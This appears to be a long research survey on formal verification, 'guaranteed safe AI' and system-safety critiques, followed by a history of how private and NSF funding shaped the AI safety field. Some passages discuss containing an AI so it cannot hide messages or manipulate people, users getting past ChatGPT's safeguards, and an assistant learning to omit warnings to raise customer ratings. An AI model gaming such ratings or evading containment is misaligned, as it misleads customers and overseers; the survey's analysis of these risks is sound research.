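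The company might settle for a proxy, such as the rating customers give at the end of a conversation. Suppose confident instructions average 4.6 out of 5, while instructions that begin with a warning about unsaved photographs average 4.1. An assistant trained on these ratings will learn to leave out the warning, because customers discover that their photographs are gone only after they have rated the conversation. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once someone makes it a target.

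Better ratings would not solve the problem of unfamiliar conditions. If every phone in the training data uploaded photographs immediately, clearing the app's data was harmless during training, and the assistant may keep recommending it to customers whose phones upload only once a week.

### The case for continuity

Some researchers see alignment as a harder version of problems that engineers already work on. Weld and Etzioni studied how a planner could avoid side effects, Moldovan and Abbeel studied how a rover could explore safely, and engineers used safety filters to monitor learned controllers. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* covers both side effects and safe exploration.

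The most ambitious version of this view is "guaranteed safe AI", the approach that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed for AI systems in general, including ones more intelligent than people. Several of the 17 authors had done the older work. Sanjit Seshia led VeHICaL, and Clark Barrett was one of the researchers who verified the ACAS Xu networks. Under their proposal, an AI system can't act on the world directly, because a verifier has to approve its output first. The approach has three parts, and each can be more or less rigorous:

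| Part | What it provides | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predictions of what an output would do in the world | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model that experts have audited, or that provably agrees with the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | A mathematical description of which effects are acceptable | Rules in ordinary language that another AI system interprets | Formal rules that cover safety comprehensively |
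| Verifier | Evidence that the system meets the specification in the model | Improvised tests | A proof, or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure |

For the disk-cleaning job, the world model describes the two commands, the specification is the rule about backups, and the verifier is the small checking program. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale, and the one at the top encodes everything people might want in every context. Anyone who could write that specification would have solved a large part of alignment, so the proposal includes the problem of capturing what people want but does not fully solve it.

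Dalrymple and colleagues expect world models to contain errors, and they want the guarantee to take this into account. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each of n steps. If a plan provably meets the specification in the model, it will meet it in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If ε is one in a thousand, this falls from about 90% over 100 steps to 37% over 1,000. They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period, monitoring it for signs that the model is wrong, and keeping a trustworthy backup system ready.

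*In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (Ammann, 2025), written by one of the co-authors, describes a version of this. The verifier only has to show that, after the next few steps, a simpler controller could still bring the system back to safety, not that an advanced controller will always be safe. This is very close to how a safety filter works.

The main argument for this effort is that testing can't rule out rare or hidden failures. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but fewer than 0.4% fail per decade now that engineers have better theory. The idea has gained some acceptance in the wider field, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has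 a section on "guaranteed safety by design".

Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This second argument is weaker, because an AI system needs to find only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. The system's knowledge may also be spread through a neural network in a form that nobody can read or check.

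### The case for a break

Critics doubt that anyone can produce either an adequate model or an adequate specification for the AI risks that worry people most. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

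Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar criticism of guaranteed safe AI. He maintains a widely used software-testing library, and argues that even a small language model is far too large to verify directly. Using a separate world model doesn't solve this, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality.

The most concrete argument was about machines that make DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed verifying that the risk of someone using a given DNA sequence to cause harm stays below a set limit. Dickson objected that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating an entire human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

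Ammann replied that a model doesn't have to be precise as long as it is sound, meaning that whatever it implies about the world is true. To show that a virus can't infect people, researchers could check whether any of its proteins would help it enter a human cell. This test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a body. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggested in a comment on Ammann's essay an even simpler rule that the machine should make only sequences on a biosafety board's approved list.

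Both replies make a proof more feasible by narrowing the question. Dickson had already pointed out that a sequence can do harm if someone inserts it directly into a human cell's DNA, and a test for viral entry would miss this. An approved list could cover this case, but only because the board's members had already judged which sequences were harmful, and the proof would then show that the machine follows the list.

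Dickson also asked how a buyer could know that a proof describes the particular machine being bought, and that the machine has no hidden defects or altered parts. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested hardware that provably reveals tampering. Such hardware might work for a machine the buyer can inspect, but a customer who talks to a chatbot over the internet can't tell which system is answering.

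The two sides mostly agree about open-ended language. Ammann writes that guaranteed safe AI isn't promising for chatbots, because specifying safety formally seems intractable in such an open domain. It suits fields that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Ammann also says that the approach doesn't aim to change an advanced system's goals, only to contain the system while people get useful work out of it. On this account, guaranteed safe AI is a substitute for alignment in some settings.

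Researchers from the older fields see the same difficulty. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports on a workshop for researchers with NSF grants for safe learning systems, most of them from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods. Safety is "less well-defined" for chatbots than for robots, according to the report, and the participants were still looking for specification languages that could express what safety means in different contexts. They also worried that planning for exaggerated worst cases could make systems so cautious that they became less safe. This is a risk for the kind of model Ammann recommends, which rules out danger by overestimating what might happen.

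Ammann's replies did not persuade Hatfield-Dodds, who complained in a comment that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss whether guarantees are feasible, but about near-future AI in general when they explain why guarantees matter. Dalrymple and colleagues begin with threats to human survival, and the criticism of that opening is fair. It is less fair to their recommendations, where they include modest steps such as chips with a remote off-switch and present guaranteed safe AI as one approach among several.

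The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much useful work people can frame as tasks with checkable answers. Ammann wants a contained AI system to return only solutions that are provably correct and provably unique. The system could then choose only between giving the answer and withholding it, leaving it almost no way to hide a message or manipulate anyone. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work could take this form. Replying to an upset customer clearly couldn't, because no reply is uniquely correct.

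### What AI-written proofs change

Until recently, proofs took so much work that few people wrote them. Verifying the operating-system core seL4 took eleven person-years, according to *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026). AI models now write many such proofs themselves. Dickson had expected AI to help with proving, but saw much less evidence that it would soon help with modelling the world or writing specifications.

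*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested the part about specifications. The AI model Claude Opus 4.8 was given 500 real problems from existing software projects, each described in ordinary language. Working alone, it solved 85% of them according to hidden tests. That figure fell to 58% when AI auditors looked for inputs on which its solutions behaved differently from the known correct ones.

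The researchers then gave the model a correct formal specification for each problem. It solved 95% of the problems as judged by the hidden tests, and almost as many when a proof was also required. About 7 percentage points of the improvement remained after the researchers accounted for the model learning which parts of the program to change. When the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than when it worked alone.

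The main weakness was in its specifications, not its proofs. Only 56% of the specifications passed an audit, and the most common fault, found in about 42% of them, was that they covered too little of the required behaviour. A similar specification for the storage company might protect every file on the main disk but not mention the archive. The assistant could provably obey it and still empty the archive. In the notation above, φ would include runs that are not in I.

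Ma and colleagues also used AI to write the correct specifications, but for that task it had access to the known solution and the hidden tests. So AI can write a good specification when someone already has the right answer to compare it with, but nobody has a complete set of right answers for open-ended advice. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that even for software, nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches an informal intention.

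AI may still be useful for writing specifications. More than half of those it wrote for realistic problems passed the audit, although the auditors were also AI systems and may have made mistakes. Other researchers are trying to train models for the task. *AuXSpec* (2026) calls specification a "fundamental barrier" that becomes more important as AI gets better at writing code and proofs. Progress is also hard to measure. As *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) explains, the strictest method is to prove that a generated specification is equivalent to a trusted one, but people have to write the trusted one and may get it wrong.

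Making proofs easier to produce helps most where people can already state what they want. *Containment Verification* (2026) offers guarantees that are "independent of alignment", but they cover only rules that engineers can state in terms of a system's actions and the software's state. This includes a rule about backups but not one against harmful advice.

### The system-safety critique

A third group of researchers thinks that both sides pay too much attention to the AI system itself. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts that defines safety mainly by a system's outputs. Dobbe draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, the branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, users, procedures and management. Dobbe's argument also applies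 to much of the work on verification.

Dobbe's central point is that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and help its operators persecute a minority. Proving that the system meets its specification would not protect that minority, and neither would aligning it with the operators' intentions, because those intentions are the danger. Conversely, a weather model used in aviation can be wrong without causing an accident, because new measurements correct its forecasts and pilots train for sudden changes.

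For the storage company, this means looking beyond the assistant's bad advice. Perhaps managers replaced support staff who would have asked about unsaved photographs, or told the engineers to keep conversations short. The company could make the app keep deleted photographs for 30 days, which would protect customers from this mistake even if the assistant kept making it.

Dobbe is especially worried about what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". Software has few physical limits, so developers keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands what it should do. Dobbe sees general-purpose AI as an extreme case and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, because nobody can make claims about a system's safety without knowing where and how people will use it.

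Guaranteed safe AI answers part of this criticism. Dalrymple and colleagues include hardware and other software in the system they want to verify, and they think the public should ideally help decide which risks are acceptable. Where nobody can predict human behaviour, they would have the world model allow for a range of reactions. This works well when a pedestrian might step into the road, but it is less helpful when a system gives advice, because almost any answer could lead to harm if the model allows for every possible reaction.

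System safety also leaves a gap when a developer releases one model for thousands of uses, because someone has to decide whether to release it before anyone has studied all those uses. Dobbe would not accept a judgment about the model alone as a judgment about safety, but tests of the model, proofs about it and research on its goals are still relevant evidence for the decision.

Dobbe and Ammann give partly similar practical advice. Ammann wants many separate applications in fields where people can write a specification and check it. Dobbe suggests that building simpler systems may be better than using general-purpose AI for many safety-critical uses.

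## Did the alignment field grow out of publicly funded safety research?

The alignment field grew only partly out of publicly funded safety research. It began mostly outside the public grant system, among philosophers and nonprofit researchers who worried about very advanced AI. Around 2015 and 2016, researchers from publicly funded robotics, control and planning began to join them, and brought methods that the field still uses.

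The alignment field's origins are easier to trace through who paid for early alignment research, where the researchers came from, and whose work they cited. Similar research problems alone don't settle whether the field grew out of publicly funded safety research, because two groups can arrive at the same problem independently.

### The private grants of 2015

Private donors paid for the first formal grant competition in AI safety. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded the year before, held a conference in Puerto Rico and published its open letter on research priorities. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million. The institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants to receive about $7 million over up to three years (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). The largest grant was about $1.5 million,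 according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015), so the typical grant was smaller than the average of about $190,000.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that then shared staff with the charity evaluator GiveWell, contributed $1,186,000 of the total. Its staff had read the applications and thought Musk's money would not cover all the good ones. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the competition as the first "explicitly seeking to fund mainstream academic work" on AI safety.

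Many recipients were established academics. Stuart Russell at Berkeley won a grant for research on how AI systems could learn what people value. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon proposed to make AI systems explain their decisions, and Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State wanted learning systems to recognise when they can't handle a new situation. Another grant went to MIRI, which was already working on superintelligent AI.

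The recipients presented this as a new kind of funding. Francesca Rossi, who led an international association of AI researchers, said the programme filled a gap in international funding. Dietterich said his project would begin work on dangers that designers "have not anticipated at all". Both had just won grants, so they had reason to stress the novelty. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its call, quoted by GiveWell, that the field had "focused on techniques that are neutral with respect to purpose". That was too sweeping, as Weld and Etzioni's planner shows, but it is consistent with how few public awards mention wrong goals.

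The sums were small by public standards. The competition paid out a little over $2 million a year, while NSF and its partners offered about $34 million in a single 2015 call on cyber-physical systems. Open Philanthropy's staff also thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere, so the resulting research can't all be credited to private donors.

People already in the field helped decide which academics joined it. Dario Amodei, later first author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, advised Open Philanthropy on the first round of applications. GiveWell disclosed that five applicants had links to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where a GiveWell analyst was an associate. It nevertheless thought the review panel had not favoured either academics or existing safety researchers. Organisers told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance,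 and some strong applicants withdrew. GiveWell suspected this was partly why few projects dealt with deep learning.

Open Philanthropy's spending then grew quickly. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events between 2005 and mid-2026, puts the funder's annual total for technical safety at $1.19 million in 2015, $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. One grant of $30 million to OpenAI accounts for most of the 2017 figure. The main recipient in 2016 was Russell's new centre at Berkeley, which received $5.6 million over two years. This was the largest early grant to a university, and NSF was already funding research on robotics and safe control there.

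### Weld's second grant

Daniel Weld is the clearest link between public funding and the private funding that came later. NSF and the Office of Naval Research helped pay for his 1994 paper with Oren Etzioni on planners that avoid harm. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute recommended $200,000 for a project in which Weld returned to the subject.

Weld's complaint was that planning algorithms "don't understand harm" and can't tell good side effects from bad ones. He proposed to give an agent a set of ethics, which he defined as social norms that people could trust it not to break knowingly. The two pieces of work compare as follows:

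| | 1994 paper | 2015 project |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A planner that knows everything relevant | Probabilistic planners and reinforcement learning |
| Danger | Harmful side effects of pursuing a goal | The same |
| What limits the agent | Conditions that a user writes down | Social norms |
| What the agent should guarantee | Its plan never breaks a "dont-disturb" constraint | It never "knowingly" violates a norm |

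The word "knowingly" matters because the newer agents can't be sure what their actions will do. Suppose a robot drops one cup in every thousand it carries. A strict ban on breaking cups would stop it from carrying any, whereas a norm against knowingly breaking them would let it work. But someone then has to decide how likely a breakage must be before the robot counts as knowingly causing it.

A machine that follows norms must also be able to tell when an action would break them, a problem Weld and Etzioni had largely avoided. Their planner could check whether a file existed, but checking whether an action is rude or invades someone's privacy is much harder. Weld listed "improved vocabulary grounding" among the advances needed, which presumably meant connecting such words to things a machine can detect.

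A year later, Weld was emphasising work on making AI systems explain themselves and on finding cases where they are confidently wrong (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Daniel Weld*). For example, a system that has seen only brown and black dogs may be certain that a white dog isn't a dog. The only publication listed for the project at that point was an opinion article.

Weld still wanted to prevent harmful plans, so he suggested that a system ask a person before carrying out an unusually clever plan that relies on a rarely used action. This would catch many strange shortcuts, but it might not have stopped the program that deleted irreplaceable documents to free disk space, because deleting files is a common action.

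Weld's interest in harm lasted two decades, but the funding for it does not seem to have been continuous, and a private call for proposals brought Weld back to the subject.

### Researchers who moved into alignment

Several researchers at Berkeley came to alignment through publicly funded work on robots. Jaime Fisac led the drone experiment that NSF's Cyber-Physical Systems programme partly funded. NSF also supported Fisac's turn to alignment through Ken Goldberg's project, which produced the paper Fisac co-wrote about a game in which only the person knows the goal. In 2024 Fisac and Andrea Bajcsy proposed safety filters for generative AI in *Human-AI Safety*.

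Pieter Abbeel took a similar route. He won one of the first Cyber-Physical Systems awards and later co-wrote the Mars rover paper on safe exploration. In 2016 he published *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with Anca Dragan, Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which introduced the kind of game that Fisac later studied.

Dragan and Dorsa Sadigh worked on both subjects at once. Their 2017 paper on learning people's driving preferences from comparisons they made lists VeHICaL's award number. AI companies later trained chatbots on comparisons too, but that similarity doesn't show that they got the idea from this paper.

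NSF supported Joshua Achiam's work at Berkeley on reinforcement learning under constraints. Achiam then joined OpenAI and, with Alex Ray and Amodei, wrote a 2019 paper that introduced a set of tests for safe exploration. It became one of the most cited papers on the subject.

These examples show that some alignment researchers came from publicly funded safety research, but not that most did, because the examples were chosen for having made that move. NSF did not set out to fund the change, which resembles the drift within existing grants that Gläser and Laudel described.

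### What *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sets out five research problems for machine learning, and its 170 references help show what it took from older work. It draws heavily on established research when discussing safe exploration, but much less when discussing wrong objectives, where it says that "less prior work exists".

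| Subject | Older engineering and AI research cited | Alignment research cited |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Reachability analysis, planning with uncertain probabilities | Low-impact agents, off-switches, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* |
| Safe exploration | Moldovan and Abbeel's rover, safe tuning of robots, robust control | None |
| Verification | Aircraft collision avoidance, motorway traffic control | None |

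On side effects, they imagine a robot that breaks a vase because the vase is in its way. An obvious remedy is to penalise the robot for every difference between the current state of the room and its initial state:

$$\text{penalty}=d(s_i,s_0)$$

Here s₀ is the initial state, sᵢ is the present state, and d measures the difference between them. But other people change the room too. If the robot loses one point for each object out of place and a colleague brings in three chairs, the robot can avoid losing three points by carrying them out again.

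Weld and Etzioni had also compared the world with its initial state. Their planner avoided this difficulty because they assumed nobody else would change anything, and because it protected only the conditions a user had listed. Amodei and colleagues didn't want people to have to list everything a robot shouldn't disturb.

They therefore suggested comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. The robot would then lose no points for the chairs. But doing nothing can cause harm, for example if the robot is already holding a heavy box. They also suggested starting from a policy known to be safe and improving it gradually. They called this "somewhat reminiscent of reachability analysis", a technique from control engineering, which they used as an analogy rather than as the basis of the method.

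Amodei and colleagues leave Weld and Etzioni's paper out of this discussion and cite it only near the end, in a list of earlier calls for safety work, where they note that it mainly concerns classical planning. They evidently knew about the closest publicly funded predecessor but did not build on its method.

By contrast, Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration "arguably the most studied" of the problems they listed. They describe letting a drone explore freely while it is far enough from the ground for another controller to rescue it. A safety filter works the same way. They cite Moldovan and Abbeel for the idea of keeping a learning agent where its actions are reversible, and Andreas Krause and colleagues for tuning robots without breaking safety limits.

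"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) praised the "impressive and successful effort" to verify the federal aircraft collision avoidance system, but noted that researchers doing this kind of work had not worked much on modern machine learning, where formal verification was often not feasible. In 2017, Katz and colleagues published proofs about neural networks for the drone version of the same system.

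The references are better evidence of where the ideas came from than of who paid for the research. Weld and Etzioni's paper had public funding, and several other cited researchers held public grants at some point, but often not when they did the cited work. Claire Tomlin and S. Shankar Sastry worked on reachability analysis years before the NSF awards for ActionWebs and VeHICaL. Krause's European grant came two years after *Concrete Problems*. These awards suggest that public funders valued this kind of research, but they can't have paid for the cited papers. Only the papers' acknowledgements could establish who did.

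The acknowledgements in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggest private funding. The only grant they list is from the Future of Life Institute to Paul Christiano, and most of the six authors worked at Google or OpenAI. But one of them, Jacob Steinhardt, already had experience of the older field. He had written a 2012 paper on verification with the roboticist Russ Tedrake, which is among the references.

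### How researchers have studied the field's origins

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) make the strongest case for continuity. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed references from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates because these gave a clear need for safe AI as a motivation and were relevant beyond one application.

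The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as mislabelled images, and the smallest with "undesirable behavior", which included agents that modify themselves or resist correction. When the researchers mapped which terms appeared together, safe reinforcement learning formed one of four clusters, and its concerns were much the same as those of control theory. They concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering.

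Their method favours that conclusion. Searching for "robust" brings in many papers on ordinary reliability, and the databases leave out the online forums where much early alignment research appeared. The researchers acknowledge this gap and say they also missed many preprints. They compared the subjects of papers rather than tracing who had learned from whom, so their results are better evidence that the two fields studied similar subjects than that one grew out of the other.

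They observe that earlier papers on training safer agents were mostly motivated by technical problems in reinforcement learning, while the stated aim of more recent ones is to match a machine's rewards to human goals. This suggests that alignment became a goal within an existing line of research, although some of the change could be relabelling.

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, give a different account. They studied a community that formed from the early 2000s around effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the far future matters greatly) and the study of threats to human survival. They looked at four ways the community maintains itself: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and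 Alignment Research* (2026) describes their study as an ethnography and notes their finding that a relatively small group has had an outsized influence on policy.

Ahmed and colleagues describe this community and deliberately leave out parallel ones. Their account is therefore good evidence that the community had its own institutions and ideas, but it doesn't show how much control engineers contributed. *A genealogy of AI safety* starts in 2005, with the founding of the Future of Humanity Institute, so it would likewise miss a planning paper from 1994. It also warns that the number of events recorded for each year partly reflects how thorough the data collection was.

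Other studies measure a different divide, between AI safety and AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as discrimination. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 from the two main ethics conferences. They used a language model to rate how far each paper engaged with the other field, and 95.4% fell into the category they call disengagement. They describe this as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper can score lowest by never mentioning the other field, as most technical papers would. No conference is devoted solely to AI safety, so they added papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to their earlier collection. They did not study the influence of funding, which they think may be one of the main causes of conflict between the two fields.

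Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a method that would suit the question of origins better, mapping co-authorship across 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. If alignment and control engineering were linked in the same way, a few researchers like those at Berkeley could have mattered a great deal. But the data begin too late to test this, and the paper states that AI safety began with the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky only as background, not as a finding.

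### Which account fits the evidence?

The evidence best fits an account in which two lines of work met around 2015 and 2016. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) gives a compatible history, in which AI safety has roots in safety engineering but became a recognisable field in the mid-2010s.

The alignment field's early institutions fit the view that it arose entirely separately from publicly funded research. Private donors created the first grant competition, and people concerned about superintelligence had already been writing about AI systems with the wrong goals. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. But this view leaves out Weld's early work, the Berkeley researchers, and almost everything that Amodei and colleagues cite on safe exploration.

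The opposite account, that alignment simply branched off from established safety research, fits safe exploration and safety filters. It does not explain why researchers concerned about advanced AI had to ask for a new kind of funding, or why Amodei and colleagues found so little earlier work on wrong objectives. Alignment did not grow solely out of either the cyber-physical systems community or the "futurist" community, which Amodei and colleagues listed separately as related to their own work in machine learning.

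The people worried about advanced AI supplied much of the motive and the early money, while older fields supplied many of the methods for keeping a learning system within limits. Machine learning researchers then combined the two. Public money paid for some of those methods and for some of the people who brought them into alignment research, but nobody seems to have measured how much it contributed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have released their collection of papers, so someone could now check the funding acknowledgements of all 1,780 safety papers.

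The answer also depends on what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a simple definition of it as any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. On that definition, Weld and Etzioni were doing AI safety research with public money in 1994, and alignment is a later part of the same field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that this definition is in tension with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their work.

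## Did public funding shift after 2022?

Governments spent more on AI safety after 2022, but much of the new money went through newly created institutions. Among established research funders, the clearest change was NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. It was small by NSF's standards, a private donor supplied a quarter of the budget, and most of the researchers it funded came from control engineering, cyber-physical systems and verification.

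### NSF's partnership with Open Philanthropy

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals published three months after ChatGPT appeared, offered $20 million for research on making learning-enabled systems safe, half in fiscal year 2023 and half in 2024. These systems have at least one component trained from data, such as the network that interprets camera images in a driverless car. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards the total as part of its work on risks from advanced AI, leaving NSF to provide about $15 million.

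ChatGPT probably didn't prompt the programme. The call followed a year of negotiation, according to a person who announced it online, and those talks would have begun well before the chatbot's release. NSF staff were also discussing the subject by September 2022. According to the agenda in CPS-VO's *2022 NSF SafeTAI Workshop* (2022), programme manager Pavithra Prabhakar presented the workshop's goals that month. She was later one of four NSF contacts for the new programme.

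Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation, Good Ventures, could read the proposals and observe the reviews, but NSF decided which proposals to fund. The donors' employees couldn't take part in a proposal, even by writing a letter of support. But NSF and the donors negotiated the call before it was issued, and outsiders can't tell which partner suggested which parts of the text. Its wording is therefore weaker evidence of NSF's own view of safety than the wording of NSF's earlier calls.

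### What applicants had to promise

Much of the call would have been familiar to control engineers. NSF wanted "end-to-end" guarantees, which cover the whole system and not just its neural network. Applicants had to state the assumptions about the operating environment on which a guarantee depended, and provide "rigorous evidence" for any claim that a system met its safety specification.

NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked any of four sections. Suppose a team wanted to build a delivery robot that crosses roads:

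- **Components.** The team describes the network that detects vehicles and explains why the robot needs one.
- **Rationale.** It explains in plain language what safety means and why it matters. The robot might have to stay out of any lane that a vehicle could reach within five seconds.
- **Safety Plan.** It lists its assumptions, such as dry roads and traffic below 60 km/h, and a technique for finding out how far the safety property holds.
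- **Validation.** It explains how it will test that technique.

Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years. Larger ones could receive up to $1.5 million over four years, but they had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system.

NSF expected less from proof than many verification researchers had. It accepted that checking a learned component for every possible input "may be difficult, if not impossible", so guarantees would often have to rest on data generated systematically from realistic but pessimistic conditions. For the delivery robot, that could mean thousands of simulated crossings with glare, rain and speeding cars. NSF also wanted ways to detect dangers nobody had predicted, including after deployment.

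Two other parts of the call were closer to alignment research. NSF wrote that safety may require "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic of learned models", to find behaviour that testing from the outside would miss. It also listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures developers must prevent. The agent that crossed lava to reach a charging tile failed in this way.

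The 2016 federal research plan had named wrongly specified goals as a danger, and NSF now mentioned a similar danger in a funding call, but only in passing. The call's list of "notions of safety" included robustness, reliability and safe behaviour in unfamiliar settings, but not the pursuit of the right goal. Applicants did not have to show in any of the four required sections that their specification captured what people wanted.

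NSF excluded defence against adversaries. Research on a robot that misses a car because of low sun was eligible, but research on one that misses it because someone has tampered with its camera was not. NSF funded research on such attacks elsewhere. In CPS-VO's award abstract *Security Foundations of Safe Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fanxin Kong warns that safe learning systems remain vulnerable to attack during training and operation.

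NSF also ruled out proposals that would improve safety mainly "as a downstream effect" of better performance on standard measures. The person who announced the call online took this to exclude research likely to make AI much more capable. A commenter replied that the exclusion was narrower and might still allow a tool for understanding models that did more to improve them than to make them safe. The commenter's reading fits the text better, since NSF did not mention safety research that also makes AI more capable.

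### Who received the money?

In the first round, NSF funded 11 projects for $10.9 million, slightly more than the nine projects and $10 million it had planned. The table sorts the funded projects by main method, based on NSF's one-paragraph summaries.

| Main method | Projects | What they work on |
|---|---|---|
| Control and monitoring during operation | 4 | Supervisors that can override robots, power systems, vehicles with a backup controller, learning in unknown environments |
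| Verification and testing | 3 | Autonomous systems with learned parts, self-driving software, AI that generates sequences |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 2 | Learning methods with safety guarantees, including one that draws on formal methods |
| Detecting unfamiliar data | 1 | Warning when a system meets data unlike its training data |
| Theory of generative AI | 1 | Checks and fail-safes for systems such as ChatGPT |

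Some projects fit more than one row, but sorting them differently would not change the overall picture much. Nine of the 11 continue research on control, verification or safe reinforcement learning. The clearest exception is Harvard's generative AI project, which promises mathematical assurance that systems won't stray from their intended behaviour. The University of California, Los Angeles and the University of Illinois also proposed to check the output of generative systems, and NSF listed alignment with "human values and societal norms" among the benefits. None of the 11 summaries mentions reverse-engineering a model, although the summaries are short and leave out a lot.

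NSF presented the programme as an extension of ordinary engineering. Federal News Network reported that the agency wanted to apply safety principles learned from bridges and airplanes to software. NSF's Michael Littman told the outlet that software should remain safe "even as it continues to adapt" to new data.

The universities' publicity emphasized ChatGPT more. Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, begins with the chatbot's release and the products that followed it. The project it describes is about learning safely in unknown environments, and is led by Nikolai Matni and George Pappas, who are members of a robotics laboratory. The companion article, ASSET's *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, uses the same opening for the project that combines reinforcement learning with formal methods. Such articles do not show that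 NSF was mostly paying for research on chatbots.

NSF planned nine more awards in the second round, which had a deadline in January 2024. Three projects that probably date from that round all concern autonomous machines:

- At Georgia Tech, Kyriakos Vamvoudakis received $400,000 for work based on control theory and formal methods, according to Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*.
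- At Purdue, Tianyi Zhang set out to find and repair faults in self-driving software. CPS-VO's *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles* describes a program that constructs traffic scenarios, searches them for ones that cause a collision, and works out which part of the software to fix.
- At the University of Delaware, Xi Peng and colleagues pointed out that a car can be unsafe even if its learned model is good. In Deep-REAL's *Safe Learning-enable System for Autonomous Vehicle*, they also consider hardware faults and an operating system that delivers decisions too late.

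The Delaware team had an advantage because it already owned suitable equipment. Team member Weisong Shi attributed winning two grants to a testbed he had been building since 2022, with three autonomous vehicles and a private 5G network (Computing Community Consortium, 2024). NSF's rule that larger projects must experiment on a real system would have favoured established robotics groups in the same way.

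### Old and new abstracts compared

The easiest way to detect relabelling is to compare a researcher's abstracts from before and after a new funding call. This comparison is possible for at least two teams in the programme.

Weiming Xiang of Augusta University was already working on safety and machine learning in 2022, when Xiang won an early-career award to study what happens when engineers upgrade the learned parts of a machine already in use. Each upgrade changes the system and may make it unsafe, according to the abstract in CPS-VO's *Enabling Trustworthy Upgrades of Machine-Learning Intensive Cyber-Physical Systems*. Xiang's share of the new project, which is joint with the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, is $270,913, according to Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*. That project addresses the danger that several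 learned components will interact in an unfamiliar environment and cause a collision.

The new project also needs a new formal language, which Xiang and colleagues are developing to express how a system behaves over time and how uncertain its learned parts are. They will test their methods on small autonomous racing cars. If the specification is that a car must not touch a wall within ten seconds, one method gives a yes-or-no result and another estimates the probability that the car meets the specification. The two abstracts describe different research problems within the same field, so this doesn't look like relabelling.

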